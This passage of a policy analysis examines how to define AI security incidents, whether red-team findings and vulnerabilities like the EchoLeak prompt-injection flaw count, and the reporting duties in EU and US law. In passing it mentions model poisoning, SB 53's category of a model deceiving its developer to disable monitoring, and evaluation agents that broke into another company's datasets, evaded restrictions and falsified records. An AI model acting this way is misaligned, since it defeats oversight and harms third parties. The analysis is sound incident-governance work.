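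It seems better to leave severity thresholds to reporting laws, which set their own, than to include one in the definition. The two-minute repair then still counts as an AI security incident in principle, which is a little absurd but harmless as long as no law requires anyone to report it.

### Losses to the operator and to others

The OECD's notes count harm to organisations and make no exception for the one that runs the AI system. One could argue for such an exception because a company can usually look after its own interests, while an injured patient depends on someone else to investigate. A public database full of corporate losses might also obscure cases like the patient's.

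Excluding the operator's losses would leave many thefts of models and money outside the definition, even though these are among the clearest attacks on AI. Other companies with the same weakness need to hear about these thefts. The operator's losses can also harm other people, since a clinic that loses income may cut its opening hours.

The practical solution is to count both external and internal harms and record them separately. AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, already has a field for each, as Agarwal and Nene report. Bieringer and colleagues use a single field for harm to "any participating stakeholder". This wording could lead a reporter to overlook people who never used the system, such as a patient whose doctor consulted the assistant without mentioning it. Dixon and Frase avoid this problem by asking whether the people affected were users or non-users.

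### Privacy loss without further damage

Disclosing personal records is harm under (c) if privacy is a right in itself. Perset and Aranda's notes on the definition don't mention privacy, but their annex treats it as a fundamental right and cites the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a law that protects it. The leak of the 41 patients' records therefore qualifies even if none of them ever loses a job, money or sleep.

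Disclosing personal data can meet both the security condition and the harm condition, so the harm condition adds little in such cases. That seems acceptable, because people value privacy for its own sake and not only as protection against fraud. The harm condition still matters for other secrets. If a user tricks a chatbot into revealing its system prompt, the disclosure breaches confidentiality but violates nobody's privacy, so it qualifies only if it causes some other harm.

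It is harder to decide when the violation occurs. Under ISO's definition, confidentiality fails as soon as information is available to unauthorised people. If the clinic had left the records on an open server and, according to the logs, nobody had opened them, the patients' privacy would have been at risk, but it would be hard to say who had violated it. However, the GDPR lists "loss of control over their personal data" among the kinds of damage a breach can cause, and the clinic would have lost control for a while. A workable rule is that the harm occurs when someone unauthorised gets the data, because otherwise an exposure of personal data could never be a near miss.

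### A breach with no provable damage

Security specialists may object that the harm condition is too strict. Suppose an intruder wears patterned glasses that make an office's facial recognition lock misidentify them as an employee. A guard finds the intruder an hour later, and nothing is missing or broken. A competent security team would record this, but under this definition it isn't an AI security incident because there is no identifiable harm.

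There is a good case for counting a break-in as an incident even when no harm is known. Other offices with the same lock are equally exposed whether or not the intruder stole a laptop. Dixon and Frase want mandatory reporting to cover near misses for a similar reason, since these resemble incidents except in outcome and can reveal what prevented the harm. The absence of known harm is also weak evidence that none occurred, because the intruder may have photographed documents, and a company that benefits from finding no harm has a reason not to look hard.

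On the other hand, the office can still record the break-in as an information security incident, and the OECD would class it as a hazard. A count of AI security incidents would also no longer measure harm if it included every break-in where the intruder took nothing. Counting the guard's wasted hour as a financial loss would make the break-in qualify, but then the open server and nearly everything else would qualify too.

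The objection is right about what organisations should record, but the definition doesn't need to change. Security teams should not use the harm condition to decide what to log. The name "AI security incident" is a problem, however, because most people would assume it includes a stranger fooling an AI lock. A company could therefore mislead customers by truthfully announcing that it had no AI security incidents last year.

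### Harm that comes late or has no identifiable victim

Harm may occur years after a compromise. An employer might find one of the clinic's leaked diagnoses in 2031 and reject a job applicant because of it. The definition has no time limit, so a data theft that looks harmless today can become an AI security incident later. An incident database therefore has to let people reclassify old entries, and its figures for any recent year will probably be too low.

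Some harm is almost certain even though nobody can identify the victims. Suppose an attacker poisons a cancer-screening model so that it misses 5% of cancers instead of its usual 3%. Among 1,000 patients with cancer, it now misses 50 cases instead of the expected 30. At the usual rate, chance alone would produce 50 or more misses less than one time in a thousand, so if nothing else has changed, the poisoning has almost certainly harmed about 20 people.

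But nobody knows which 20 of the 50 cases the poisoning caused, so the probability that it caused any given patient's harm is 40%. If each patient had to prove that the poisoning was more likely than not the cause, all 50 would fail. The definition requires only that the compromise led to a harm, not that the victims be identified. CSET's taxonomy for the AI Incident Database is stricter, since tangible harm must affect a specific and "potentially identifiable" entity. Whether 20 unknown people among 50 known ones meet that test is debatable.

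Harm is harder to detect in smaller organisations. A hospital with 100 such patients might see five missed cases instead of the expected three. Without any poisoning, five or more would still occur by chance nearly one time in five, so the hospital couldn't show that the poisoning had harmed anyone, even though its patients faced the same increase in risk. To find out, it would have to pool its figures with those of other hospitals that use the model.

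## Whether vulnerabilities and red-team findings count

Researchers often find vulnerabilities in AI systems before anyone has used them to do harm. EchoLeak, a serious prompt-injection flaw in the widely used Microsoft 365 Copilot, is an example if Microsoft is right that it affected no customers.

Bieringer and colleagues have changed the relevant wording of their definition twice, so whether a finding like this is an AI security incident depends partly on the version used.

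### From "potentially affected" to "is affected"

In the versions of December 2024 and February 2025, an event met the security condition if an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability was "actually or potentially affected". Bieringer and colleagues explained that including potential effects let them cover red-team results and "vulnerabilities with unknown statuses of exploitation". Even then, they wrote that it might be better in the long run to include only incidents with identified harm.

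The early reporting form reflected the same intention. Red-team findings and real attacks went on the same form, and a field called "materialization status" recorded whether testers had found a vulnerability or someone had exploited a deployed system.

*Position: Mind the Gap* (August 2025) used a phrase from US cybersecurity, "actually or potentially jeopardizes". In 2026 the group dropped potential cases from its definition, which now requires that confidentiality, integrity or availability "is affected". Vulnerabilities are defined separately. An AI vulnerability is an exploitable weakness in an asset or protective measure that is "a potential cause of an unwanted AI security incident".

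Bieringer and colleagues credit that definition to the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, but it combines two of ISO's entries. ISO defines a *threat* as the potential cause of an unwanted incident, and a vulnerability as what the threat exploits. Under the combined definition, a weakness that could lead only to harmless compromises is not an AI vulnerability, because an AI security incident requires a listed harm. It would still be a vulnerability under ISO's definition. Few weaknesses are that harmless, so this difference probably matters little in practice.

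### Where "actually or potentially jeopardizes" comes from

The phrase "actually or potentially jeopardizes" goes back at least to March 2006, when NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 200), a mandatory standard for US federal agencies, used it to define an incident. The definition covers occurrences that jeopardize, or could jeopardize, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information in it. It also covers violations of security policies and imminent threats of such violations.

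To jeopardise something is to put it in danger, so an occurrence can *actually* jeopardise a system's confidentiality before any secret gets out. For example, a stranger who logs in with a stolen password has jeopardised confidentiality even without opening a file. "Potentially jeopardizes" is a weaker condition, because it covers an occurrence that only might put the system in danger. Read literally, the August 2025 edit therefore loosened the security condition.

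FIPS 200 limits the breadth of "potentially" by applying it to an "occurrence", meaning something that happens. It defines a vulnerability separately, as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. A bug that has gone unnoticed in a program for two years is a vulnerability and not an occurrence, however dangerous it is. "Potentially" seems better suited to events that a security team hasn't yet explained, such as an unknown program running on a server. The 2024 definition of an AI security incident began with the OECD's "event, circumstance, or series of events". An unnoticed bug is arguably a circumstance, so "potentially" covers more in that definition than it does in FIPS 200.

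Congress chose a different adverb. The definition it enacted in December 2014, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020), covers an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the same three properties. Both changes matter for vulnerabilities and tests:

- "Imminently" requires the danger to be close. An intruder who has an administrator's password and is working on the last lock before the model weights would qualify. EchoLeak in the weeks before Aim Labs found it would not, as far as anyone knows. If someone had published working instructions while Copilot was still unpatched, the danger would arguably have become imminent overnight, with no change to the software.
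- "Without lawful authority" leaves out a red team that has the owner's permission, even if it breaks in. FIPS 200 has no such words.

In NIST's online glossary, some of the agency's publications take "potentially" from FIPS 200 and others take "imminently" from the statute, while SP 800-128 cites the statute for a sentence that contains "potentially". Newer documents have moved towards the statute's wording. According to NIST's *Computer Security Incident*, a more recent glossary entry, the third revision of the agency's guide to incident response uses "imminently". So does the 2022 edition of a glossary for national security systems, whose 2015 edition had "actual or potential jeopardy". Bieringer and colleagues therefore adopted the older wording while US agencies were abandoning it.

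There is also a version for AI. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), released a playbook for sharing information about AI security voluntarily. NIST's *AI Incident Response* takes its working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident from the playbook: an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the security of an AI system, or of other systems that it enables or creates. The playbook covers vulnerabilities as well, but as a separate kind of information to share. (The US statute on reporting cyber incidents is narrower, and U.S. Code excludes whatever "imminently, but not actually" jeopardises a system.)

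None of these federal definitions contains a list of harms, so an agency that changes "actually" to "potentially" relaxes its only test of whether an event has gone far enough to count as an incident. The combined definition has two such tests, one for the compromise and one for the harm, and the 2024 wording relaxed only the first.

### Four combinations of compromise and harm

A compromise can be actual or potential, and so can a harm, which gives four kinds of case:

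| | Harm has happened | Harm could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise has happened | An attacker poisons a hospital's triage system, which then sends urgent cases to the back of the queue | An intruder in patterned glasses fools an office's facial recognition lock and takes nothing |
| Compromise could happen, or may have happened | A hospital suspects tampering and switches off an AI scan reader, and a patient gets treatment late | Researchers find EchoLeak, or a red team finds a similar flaw before release |

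The 2024 text required both that a property be actually or potentially affected and that the event "leads to" one of the listed harms. It therefore excluded any event that had not yet caused harm, even if a property was actually affected. EchoLeak met the security condition but failed the harm condition, because nobody is known to have been harmed by it. The same is true of nearly every red-team finding, since red teams try to find weaknesses before anyone is harmed. So the definition excluded most of what Bieringer and colleagues said it included, and it already limited incidents to those with identified harm, as they suggested it should.

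"Potentially" was presumably meant to apply to the whole sentence, so that a potential effect only had to lead to a potential harm. But the definition takes "leads to" from the OECD, which uses that phrase for incidents and "could plausibly lead to" for hazards, so it is hard to read "leads to" here as meaning "could plausibly lead to".

Tests can cause actual compromises, not only potential ones. When a red team gets a model to reveal a secret, the compromise is only potential, because the secret has reached only people whom the owner allowed to try. They have shown that a stranger could do the same. (The narrower wording proposed for integrity should make this explicit by applying "without authorisation" to the manipulation as well as the alteration, because a tester also manipulates a system into behaving outside its intended purpose.) But an owner can only give permission for its own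 systems. The break-in at Hugging Face began as an internal evaluation at OpenAI, and the agents had no authority over another company's datasets. A red team that deletes real appointments while testing a live medical system has also caused actual harm, even if the project was called a test.

### A suspected breach that turns out to be false

The word "potentially" added only one combination to the 2024 text, that of potential compromise and actual harm. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to flag urgent brain scans. One evening the security team finds that the cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights no longer matches the one on file. Somebody may have replaced the model, so the team switches it off for two days. Radiologists go back to reading the scans in order of arrival, and one patient with a bleed gets treatment three hours late. The investigation then finds that the weights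 were intact and that an engineer had copied the wrong fingerprint into the file.

On the first evening, the model had potentially been affected and the event led to an injury, so the event was an AI security incident under the 2024 text. It seems not to be one under the 2026 text, because nobody had tampered with anything.

A deliberate shutdown should not in itself count as a compromise of availability, because a system's operator decides when the system is available. Read literally, ISO's definition implies that the hospital compromised the tool's availability, since authorised radiologists couldn't use it for two days. The false alarm would then qualify as an incident, but every planned software update would also be a loss of availability. If an attacker really had replaced the weights, the shutdown would have been a consequence of a compromise, and the delayed treatment would count as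 indirect harm.

The example also shows that "potentially affected" has two meanings. It can mean that a system *may have been* compromised and nobody knows yet, as on the hospital's first evening, or that a system *could be* compromised in future, as with a flaw that testers have just found. The hospital has to find out what happened, and usually can. A developer with a new red-team finding doesn't have to investigate a possible past compromise, but does have to fix the flaw. In their comment on the 2024 wording, Bieringer and colleagues mentioned vulnerabilities of unknown exploitation status and red-team results as if they were one problem.

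The definition doesn't need to include suspected compromises. The hospital doesn't know whether it has had an AI security incident, just as a doctor may not know whether a patient with chest pain has had a heart attack, but that uncertainty is no reason to redefine heart attacks to include chest pain. The hospital could file the provisional report suggested earlier for uncertain causal links, then withdraw it after tracing the mismatch to the engineer. If the definition includes "potentially", whether the event counts as an incident depends on how much the hospital knows at the time, and the hospital could keep it an incident indefinitely by never finishing the investigation.

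The four cases come out as follows:

| Case | 2024 text | 2026 text | FIPS 200 | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned triage system | Incident | Incident | Incident | AI incident |
| Intruder who takes nothing | No | No | Incident | AI hazard |
| False alarm over the scan reader | Incident, at least until the team rules out tampering | No | Incident, at least until the team rules out tampering | Doubtful |
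| EchoLeak | No | No | Doubtful, because a flaw is not an occurrence | AI hazard |

The OECD's answer for the false alarm is doubtful because the scan reader was working correctly and the harm came from *not* using it.

### Reasons to count potential compromises

The simplest argument for counting EchoLeak is that it gave an early warning. Other companies sell assistants that read both strangers' emails and private files. Their engineers could learn from EchoLeak, before a customer lost anything, that this combination is dangerous. If a reporting scheme covered only cases that had caused harm, the warning would always come after someone had been harmed.

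That is a good argument for reporting vulnerabilities, but it doesn't show that they should be called incidents. A warning about Copilot is just as useful under either name. The name matters only where a duty depends on it. If companies must report incidents but not vulnerabilities, many will keep vulnerabilities to themselves, and widening the definition of an incident is a quick way to widen the duty. A law can also require companies to report vulnerabilities under a separate deadline and conditions.

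Someone outside the company may have nowhere to send a warning. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, found that 36% of them, about 95 companies, had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% explicitly addressed AI security in their disclosure documents. The first did so in 2018, and vendors as a group clarified their policies after academics had raised the subject and after real incidents had occurred. A researcher who finds the next EchoLeak in a product from one of the 95 companies can write to a general support address, with no assurance that anyone will act on the report. These companies need an inbox for vulnerability reports and someone who reads it, which no definition of an incident can provide.

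The argument from near misses has more evidence behind it in other fields than in AI. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries systematically collect near misses to help detect problems, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Some AI databases do allow for near misses in their definitions. The AI Incident Database covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, and AIAAIC includes events that potentially cause harm.

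But a near miss is something that happened, so a vulnerability that nobody has used isn't one. The intruder with the patterned glasses got through the lock of a real office, and an investigator can ask how long the intruder was inside, why no alarm went off and what brought the guard to that floor. Those questions don't apply to an unused flaw. An airline that studies near-collisions also keeps a list of worn parts, and it learns different things from each. Learning from near misses is therefore a reason to record actual compromises that did no harm, but it gives little support to counting red-team findings as incidents.

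The remaining argument is that many AI systems share the same flaw. Dozens of products may run on one language model, and a trick that works on one may work on all of them. If a flaw affected forty products but harmed the customers of only one, counting only harmful compromises would make it look like a problem with that one product. Bieringer and colleagues address this concern by asking on their form whether an incident could affect other AI systems, a field requested by a quarter of the experts they consulted. But they acknowledge that how well even known attacks carry over to other practical systems is an open research question.

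By this argument, the flaw is better recorded as a single vulnerability with a list of affected products than as an incident. An incident happens to a particular system at a particular time and harms someone, whereas a shared flaw has no single owner or date. If each of the forty vendors recorded it as an incident, the database would hold forty records of events that never took place. It would omit the other thirty-nine vendors if only one did so.

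### Reasons not to count them

The most practical objection to counting red-team findings as incidents is their volume. Testers can let a program try 10,000 variations of a jailbreak on a chatbot overnight. If 3% succeed, the testers have 300 potential compromises, all of which may come from one weakness. *Position: Mind the Gap* predicts that incidents will be more frequent with AI than with ordinary software and recommends machine-readable reports for that reason. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar burden in monitoring, where people must spend time sorting and validating large numbers of alerts.

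AI also makes flaws easier to find. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of published software vulnerabilities, cites memory flaws that Google's agent Big Sleep found in the widely used SQLite database engine. These are conventional bugs, but AI systems contain a lot of conventional software, and a similar agent could search for prompts that break other models.

To answer part of this objection, the testers should file one report on the weakness, with some of the 300 prompts as evidence, just as a software vendor doesn't request a new CVE number for every input that triggers the same crash. Someone still has to decide which prompts share a cause, and that is harder for a neural network than for a program in which an engineer can point to the faulty line. Bieringer and colleagues expect reviewing and labelling incidents to become resource-intensive, and propose a governance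 body like the organisations that assign CVE numbers. Such a body could handle more reports if it didn't have to treat every weakness as an incident.

Counting findings would also distort statistics. Imagine two companies with similar products:

| | Red-team findings | Harmful compromises | Total "incidents" if findings count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 60 | 1 | 61 |
| Company B | 0 | 4 | 4 |

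Suppose Company A tests its systems thoroughly and has had one harmful compromise, while Company B has never hired a red team and attackers have harmed its customers four times. If red-team findings counted as incidents, Company A's many findings would give it the higher total, and anyone comparing totals would buy from Company B. A sensible database would publish findings and incidents separately, but if they are different enough to separate, there is no benefit in calling both incidents.

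Counting every finding as an incident could lead companies to test less. If they had to report each finding to a regulator and explain it to their customers, some managers would order fewer tests, and others would ask the testers to present their results orally. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because there is no record of tests that nobody runs. The effect seems more likely where reports become public or raise insurance premiums than where they go to a confidential repository.

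Defenders of a broad definition can answer that the law could require testing, so that a company couldn't avoid bad results by not looking. That would lead to more tests, but a reluctant company could still comply by running an easy test, and companies will look harder for problems if the findings don't embarrass them.

Publishing a red-team finding can also help attackers, since perhaps nobody outside the organization knew about it. The usual response is to delay publication until there is a fix. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* gives a way to measure this delay, the "disclosure gap", the number of days between when a CVE number is reserved and when it is published. A vendor reserves the number after accepting a report or confirming the flaw, so during the gap the vendor knows about a vulnerability that is not yet public.

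This worked for EchoLeak because Microsoft could repair its own service. Many weaknesses of AI models have no fix, so the gap has no natural end. *Position: Mind the Gap* suggests that an independent, trusted organisation receive the reports and publish some of them only in aggregate, or not at all. It could also demonstrate a weakness on a substitute model, vouch that the substitute behaves like the original, and keep the original's identity secret. Other developers could then study the problem, but an attacker who reads about the substitute can try the same method on every popular model in an afternoon. The organisation would also hold a large collection of unfixed flaws that attackers would want to steal.

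The danger of helping attackers is therefore more an objection to careless publication than to a broad definition. It still affects the definition somewhat, because incident reports often have short deadlines and wide audiences. These are reasonable for an attack that is under way, but a flaw known only to its finder should be shared with few people and leave enough time for a repair.

On balance, it seems right not to count EchoLeak as an AI security incident. The arguments for counting it show that people need to hear about such flaws, and one of them shows that a different kind of record would inform people better. Using one label for both vulnerabilities and incidents directly harms the statistics. The 2026 wording is better than earlier wordings on this point, provided that vulnerabilities are recorded elsewhere.

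### Linked records for vulnerabilities and incidents

Bieringer and colleagues now describe vulnerabilities and incidents in separate records, and each record can link to several of the other kind. EchoLeak would get a vulnerability record with no incidents attached. If a law firm later found in its logs that someone had used the flaw to steal a client's merger plans, the firm would file an incident and link it to the existing record. Nobody would have to reclassify EchoLeak, and readers could see both the flaw and the harm it later caused.

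Vulnerability records also work well for red-team findings, but testers often attack a copy of a model without the filters and account limits of the finished product. *Position: Mind the Gap* notes that such measures, even when they don't provide real security, may make an attack difficult enough that a weakness never causes an incident. The record should therefore state what the testers attacked and which defences were switched on, so that readers can tell whether the flaw threatens users of the finished product or exists only in the test copy.

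The separation leaves a gap for actual compromises that did no known harm. The weak office lock gets a vulnerability record, but the intrusion gets no record because it is neither an AI security incident nor a weakness. There is also no record of the hour that the manufacturer's weights spent on an open server. People studying near misses would learn the most from events like these. The form could accept them with little downside if reporters could mark an event as a near miss, meaning an actual compromise with no known harm, and if the database left near misses out of its count of incidents.

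### The OECD's hazards

The OECD's category of AI hazards includes both EchoLeak and the intruder, so it leaves no gap between vulnerabilities and incidents. It also suits policymakers, who may care more about how bad the harm could be than about whether the cause is a flaw or a break-in.

The hazard category is too coarse for security work. A count of hazards would combine the intruder, the open server, EchoLeak and an untested medical chatbot that no one has attacked. An engineer who wants to know which have a fix, or which involve someone who might try again, has to open every entry.

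Hazards and vulnerabilities also differ. An AI vulnerability is a weakness that *can* be exploited to cause an incident, whereas a hazard must *plausibly* lead to one. A backdoor attack that works only if the attacker already controls the developer's whole training process may be a vulnerability without being much of a hazard, since such an attacker could cause more harm by simpler means. EchoLeak stopped being a hazard in Copilot once Microsoft fixed the flaw, because it could no longer plausibly lead to an AI incident there, but the vulnerability record is still worth keeping for everyone who builds similar assistants.

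A database could easily combine the two schemes by filing EchoLeak as a vulnerability and adding the OECD's label, "AI hazard", for policy readers. The label would show whether the danger had led to harm, and the vulnerability record would identify what to repair.

### Reporting flaws of every kind

*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) makes a broader proposal, under which people would report flaws whether or not they relate to security. It combines a system modelled on CVE for judging flaws in AI with extended versions of model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its intended use. Bieringer and colleagues point out that a flaw needs neither an adversary nor a vulnerability to be reportable, and they call the proposal "orthogonal" to their own.

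*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to general-purpose models and the outside researchers who test them. It calls for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a way to send a report to every developer whose model may have the same flaw. A definition can't replace the legal protection, because a researcher who fears a lawsuit won't report a finding, however it is classified. The two approaches are compatible, and Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, co-wrote both this paper and the 2026 definition.

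A major advantage of flaw reporting is that the person who notices a problem doesn't have to diagnose it. A doctor who sees that a diagnostic tool keeps missing Disease B can't know whether the developer had too few training examples of it or an attacker removed them. The doctor therefore can't complete a vulnerability form that requires an attack the weakness makes possible, but can file a flaw report with only the scans and the tool's wrong answers. Someone with access to the training data can then find the cause.

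The disadvantage is that "flaw" covers almost everything an AI system does badly. Reports of poisoned data, poor translations and offensive jokes would arrive in the same queue, making the volume problem worse than with vulnerabilities alone. A developer can discuss a poor translation publicly on the day it is reported, but should keep a vulnerability like EchoLeak confidential until it is patched. If staff take three weeks to identify the sensitive reports, the delay could do more damage than a badly designed form.

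Flaw reporting is therefore more useful for intake than as a replacement for the other categories. A vendor could use one inbox for every kind of problem and first ask whether someone could exploit the problem on purpose. If the answer was "yes" or "don't know", the report would go to the security team the same day, without being published. The team could then open a vulnerability record, and also an incident record if anyone had already been hurt. For the doctor's report on Disease B, the answer would at first be "don't know". If the developer then found that it had simply never collected enough scans, the report would go back to the people who maintain the model.

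## How laws on AI and cybersecurity define what must be reported

A company that discovers a security problem in its AI may have to report it to a regulator, whatever its staff call the problem. Some laws define a reportable incident by harm, and others by a loss of protection. They also differ on whether potential damage is enough and on how soon the company must report.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

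Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report every serious incident. An incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of four harms, which are much like those in the OECD's definition: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

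The definition doesn't mention security. If a recruitment tool starts rejecting candidates because of their ethnicity, the provider has the same duty to report it whether an attacker poisoned the training data or the developer chose it badly.

The Act doesn't define "incident" on its own, and nobody has to report one that isn't serious. In its draft guidance, the European Commission sets the threshold for "serious" fairly high. A hospital stay is enough to make harm to health serious, but property must be so damaged that it can no longer serve its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A disruption is irreversible if, for example, a hospital loses patient data that it can't reconstruct. The Act's item on fundamental rights doesn't contain the word "serious", but the guidance limits it to significant interference on a large scale. The Commission argues that authorities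 could otherwise receive reports that require no action.

The provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which the Act defines as an act that harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several member states. Under the guidance, however, a widespread infringement must be reported only if it is also a serious incident, so potential harm alone does not have to be reported.

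Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before it alters an attacked system in a way that could hamper a later inquiry into the causes. The guidance gives software updates, configuration changes and overwritten training data as examples. A provider that wants to retrain a poisoned model should therefore notify the authorities first, but it doesn't need to wait for their permission.

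Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of an AI system that is a medical device to report only infringements of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own rules for reporting injuries. Poisoning a hospital's triage system could therefore injure patients without any report under the AI Act.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

It is hard to establish whether Article 73 binds anyone in December 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed many of the rules on high-risk systems, but not Article 73. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) lists the duty to report serious incidents as in force since 2 August 2026, and an online copy of the European Union's *Article 73* shows the same date.

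Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the delay applies to Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Section 1 sets the rules for which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it seems that no system is legally high-risk and that Article 73 therefore binds no providers.

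The amended Article 111 exempts operators of high-risk systems from the Act if the system goes on the market before the postponed rules start, unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. According to a recital to the Omnibus, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A private employer's recruitment tool that goes on sale in December 2026 could therefore stay outside Article 73 unless its design changes significantly.

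The recital on the delay cites late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. It doesn't mention an early start for incident reports, so it doesn't support the idea that legislators left the date of Article 73 alone because they wanted reports to start in 2026. A cautious provider might still report a death, but it would have trouble finding out how. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the Commission had not published its final guidance by July 2026, and that only a few member states had notified it of their contact points.

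Once the duty applies, some reports will go to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. Under the Omnibus, these include reports on most high-risk systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they run on.

### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

A separate duty already applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act calls models "with systemic risk". Article 55 requires their providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

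The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. Companies can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply. Signatories have two days to report disrupted infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other listed harms, as under Article 73. The code adds a five-day limit for "a serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights.

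The code defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage, by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. Under this definition, an intruder who opens the weights without copying them has exfiltrated them. A company must report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved, even without proof. The first report covers what the company knows about the dates, the harm, the chain of events and its own response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

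The code has a separate term, "near miss", for a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A company doesn't have to report a near miss on its own, and it includes data on near misses only if they seem connected to a serious incident it is already reporting.

Whether a breach without harm must be reported is less certain. The five-day limit is part of a commitment to report *serious incidents*, and the code's glossary says that the AI Act's definitions prevail over any other interpretation. The Act defines a serious incident by the four results listed above, which don't include a security breach. On a strict reading, the five-day limit would apply only to breaches that also cause a listed harm. The European Commission's Recital 115 gives this reading some support, because it discusses serious incidents caused by a model separately from the protection of models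 against theft.

The broader reading seems better. The code lists serious cybersecurity breaches alongside death and damage to property as outcomes that must be reported, and a separate listing would be odd if breaches counted only when they caused those other harms. The five-day limit, as act legal presents it, also has no condition about harm. A signatory would be unwise to rely on the strict reading, but a company that hasn't signed the code could reasonably use it to argue that Article 55 doesn't cover a harmless breach.

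### Death or bodily injury in California and New York

SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026 according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* (2025), covers developers of frontier models. These are general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

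1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that "results in death or bodily injury";
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

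A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

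Only the first kind requires a breach of security in the ordinary sense, and it also requires physical injury. The fourth requires no harm. A developer may therefore have to report that a model deceived it in order to switch off monitoring, even if nobody was hurt, but it doesn't have to report the theft of the same model's weights unless the theft leads to physical injury.

The fourth kind excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Testers who set out to see whether a model will lie about disabling a monitor can therefore write up a positive result without reporting it to the state. The exclusion is sensible, since a reporting duty could discourage such tests, but whether it applies depends on what the test was for. The evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face was a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI had not designed it to make the agents get round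 its restrictions or falsify records, so the exclusion arguably doesn't cover that behaviour. To be reportable, the behaviour would also have to be deceptive enough and raise catastrophic risk enough.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only once someone has been hurt, so the 24-hour duty can only help prevent further harm.

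New York's RAISE Act originally set a much higher threshold than California's law, requiring a safety incident to be tied to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopts California's term and definition, so stolen model weights count only if physical injury results. The Act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

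### Near misses and exploited flaws in EU cybersecurity law

The EU's NIS2 Directive sets security duties for organisations in sectors such as energy, health, banking and cloud computing. It defines an incident as "an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or of services that run on networks and information systems. This list includes authenticity as well as the three properties in the combined definition of an AI security incident. The directive's definition covers events with any cause, whether or not they involve AI.

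Organisations must report only *significant* incidents. An incident is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, severe disruption of the organisation's services or financial loss, or considerable damage to other people. Organisations therefore report only security breaches that have happened, including those that could cause such harm but have not yet done so. The organisation sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

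NIS2 defines near misses separately from incidents, as events that could have compromised data or services but were prevented or did not materialise. Organisations may report them voluntarily. This definition is narrower than the OECD's. If an intruder gets into a hospital's AI scheduling system and leaves without doing any damage, the OECD would class this as a near miss. Under NIS2 it is already an incident because the intruder compromised the system; it would be a near miss if the firewall had stopped the intruder.

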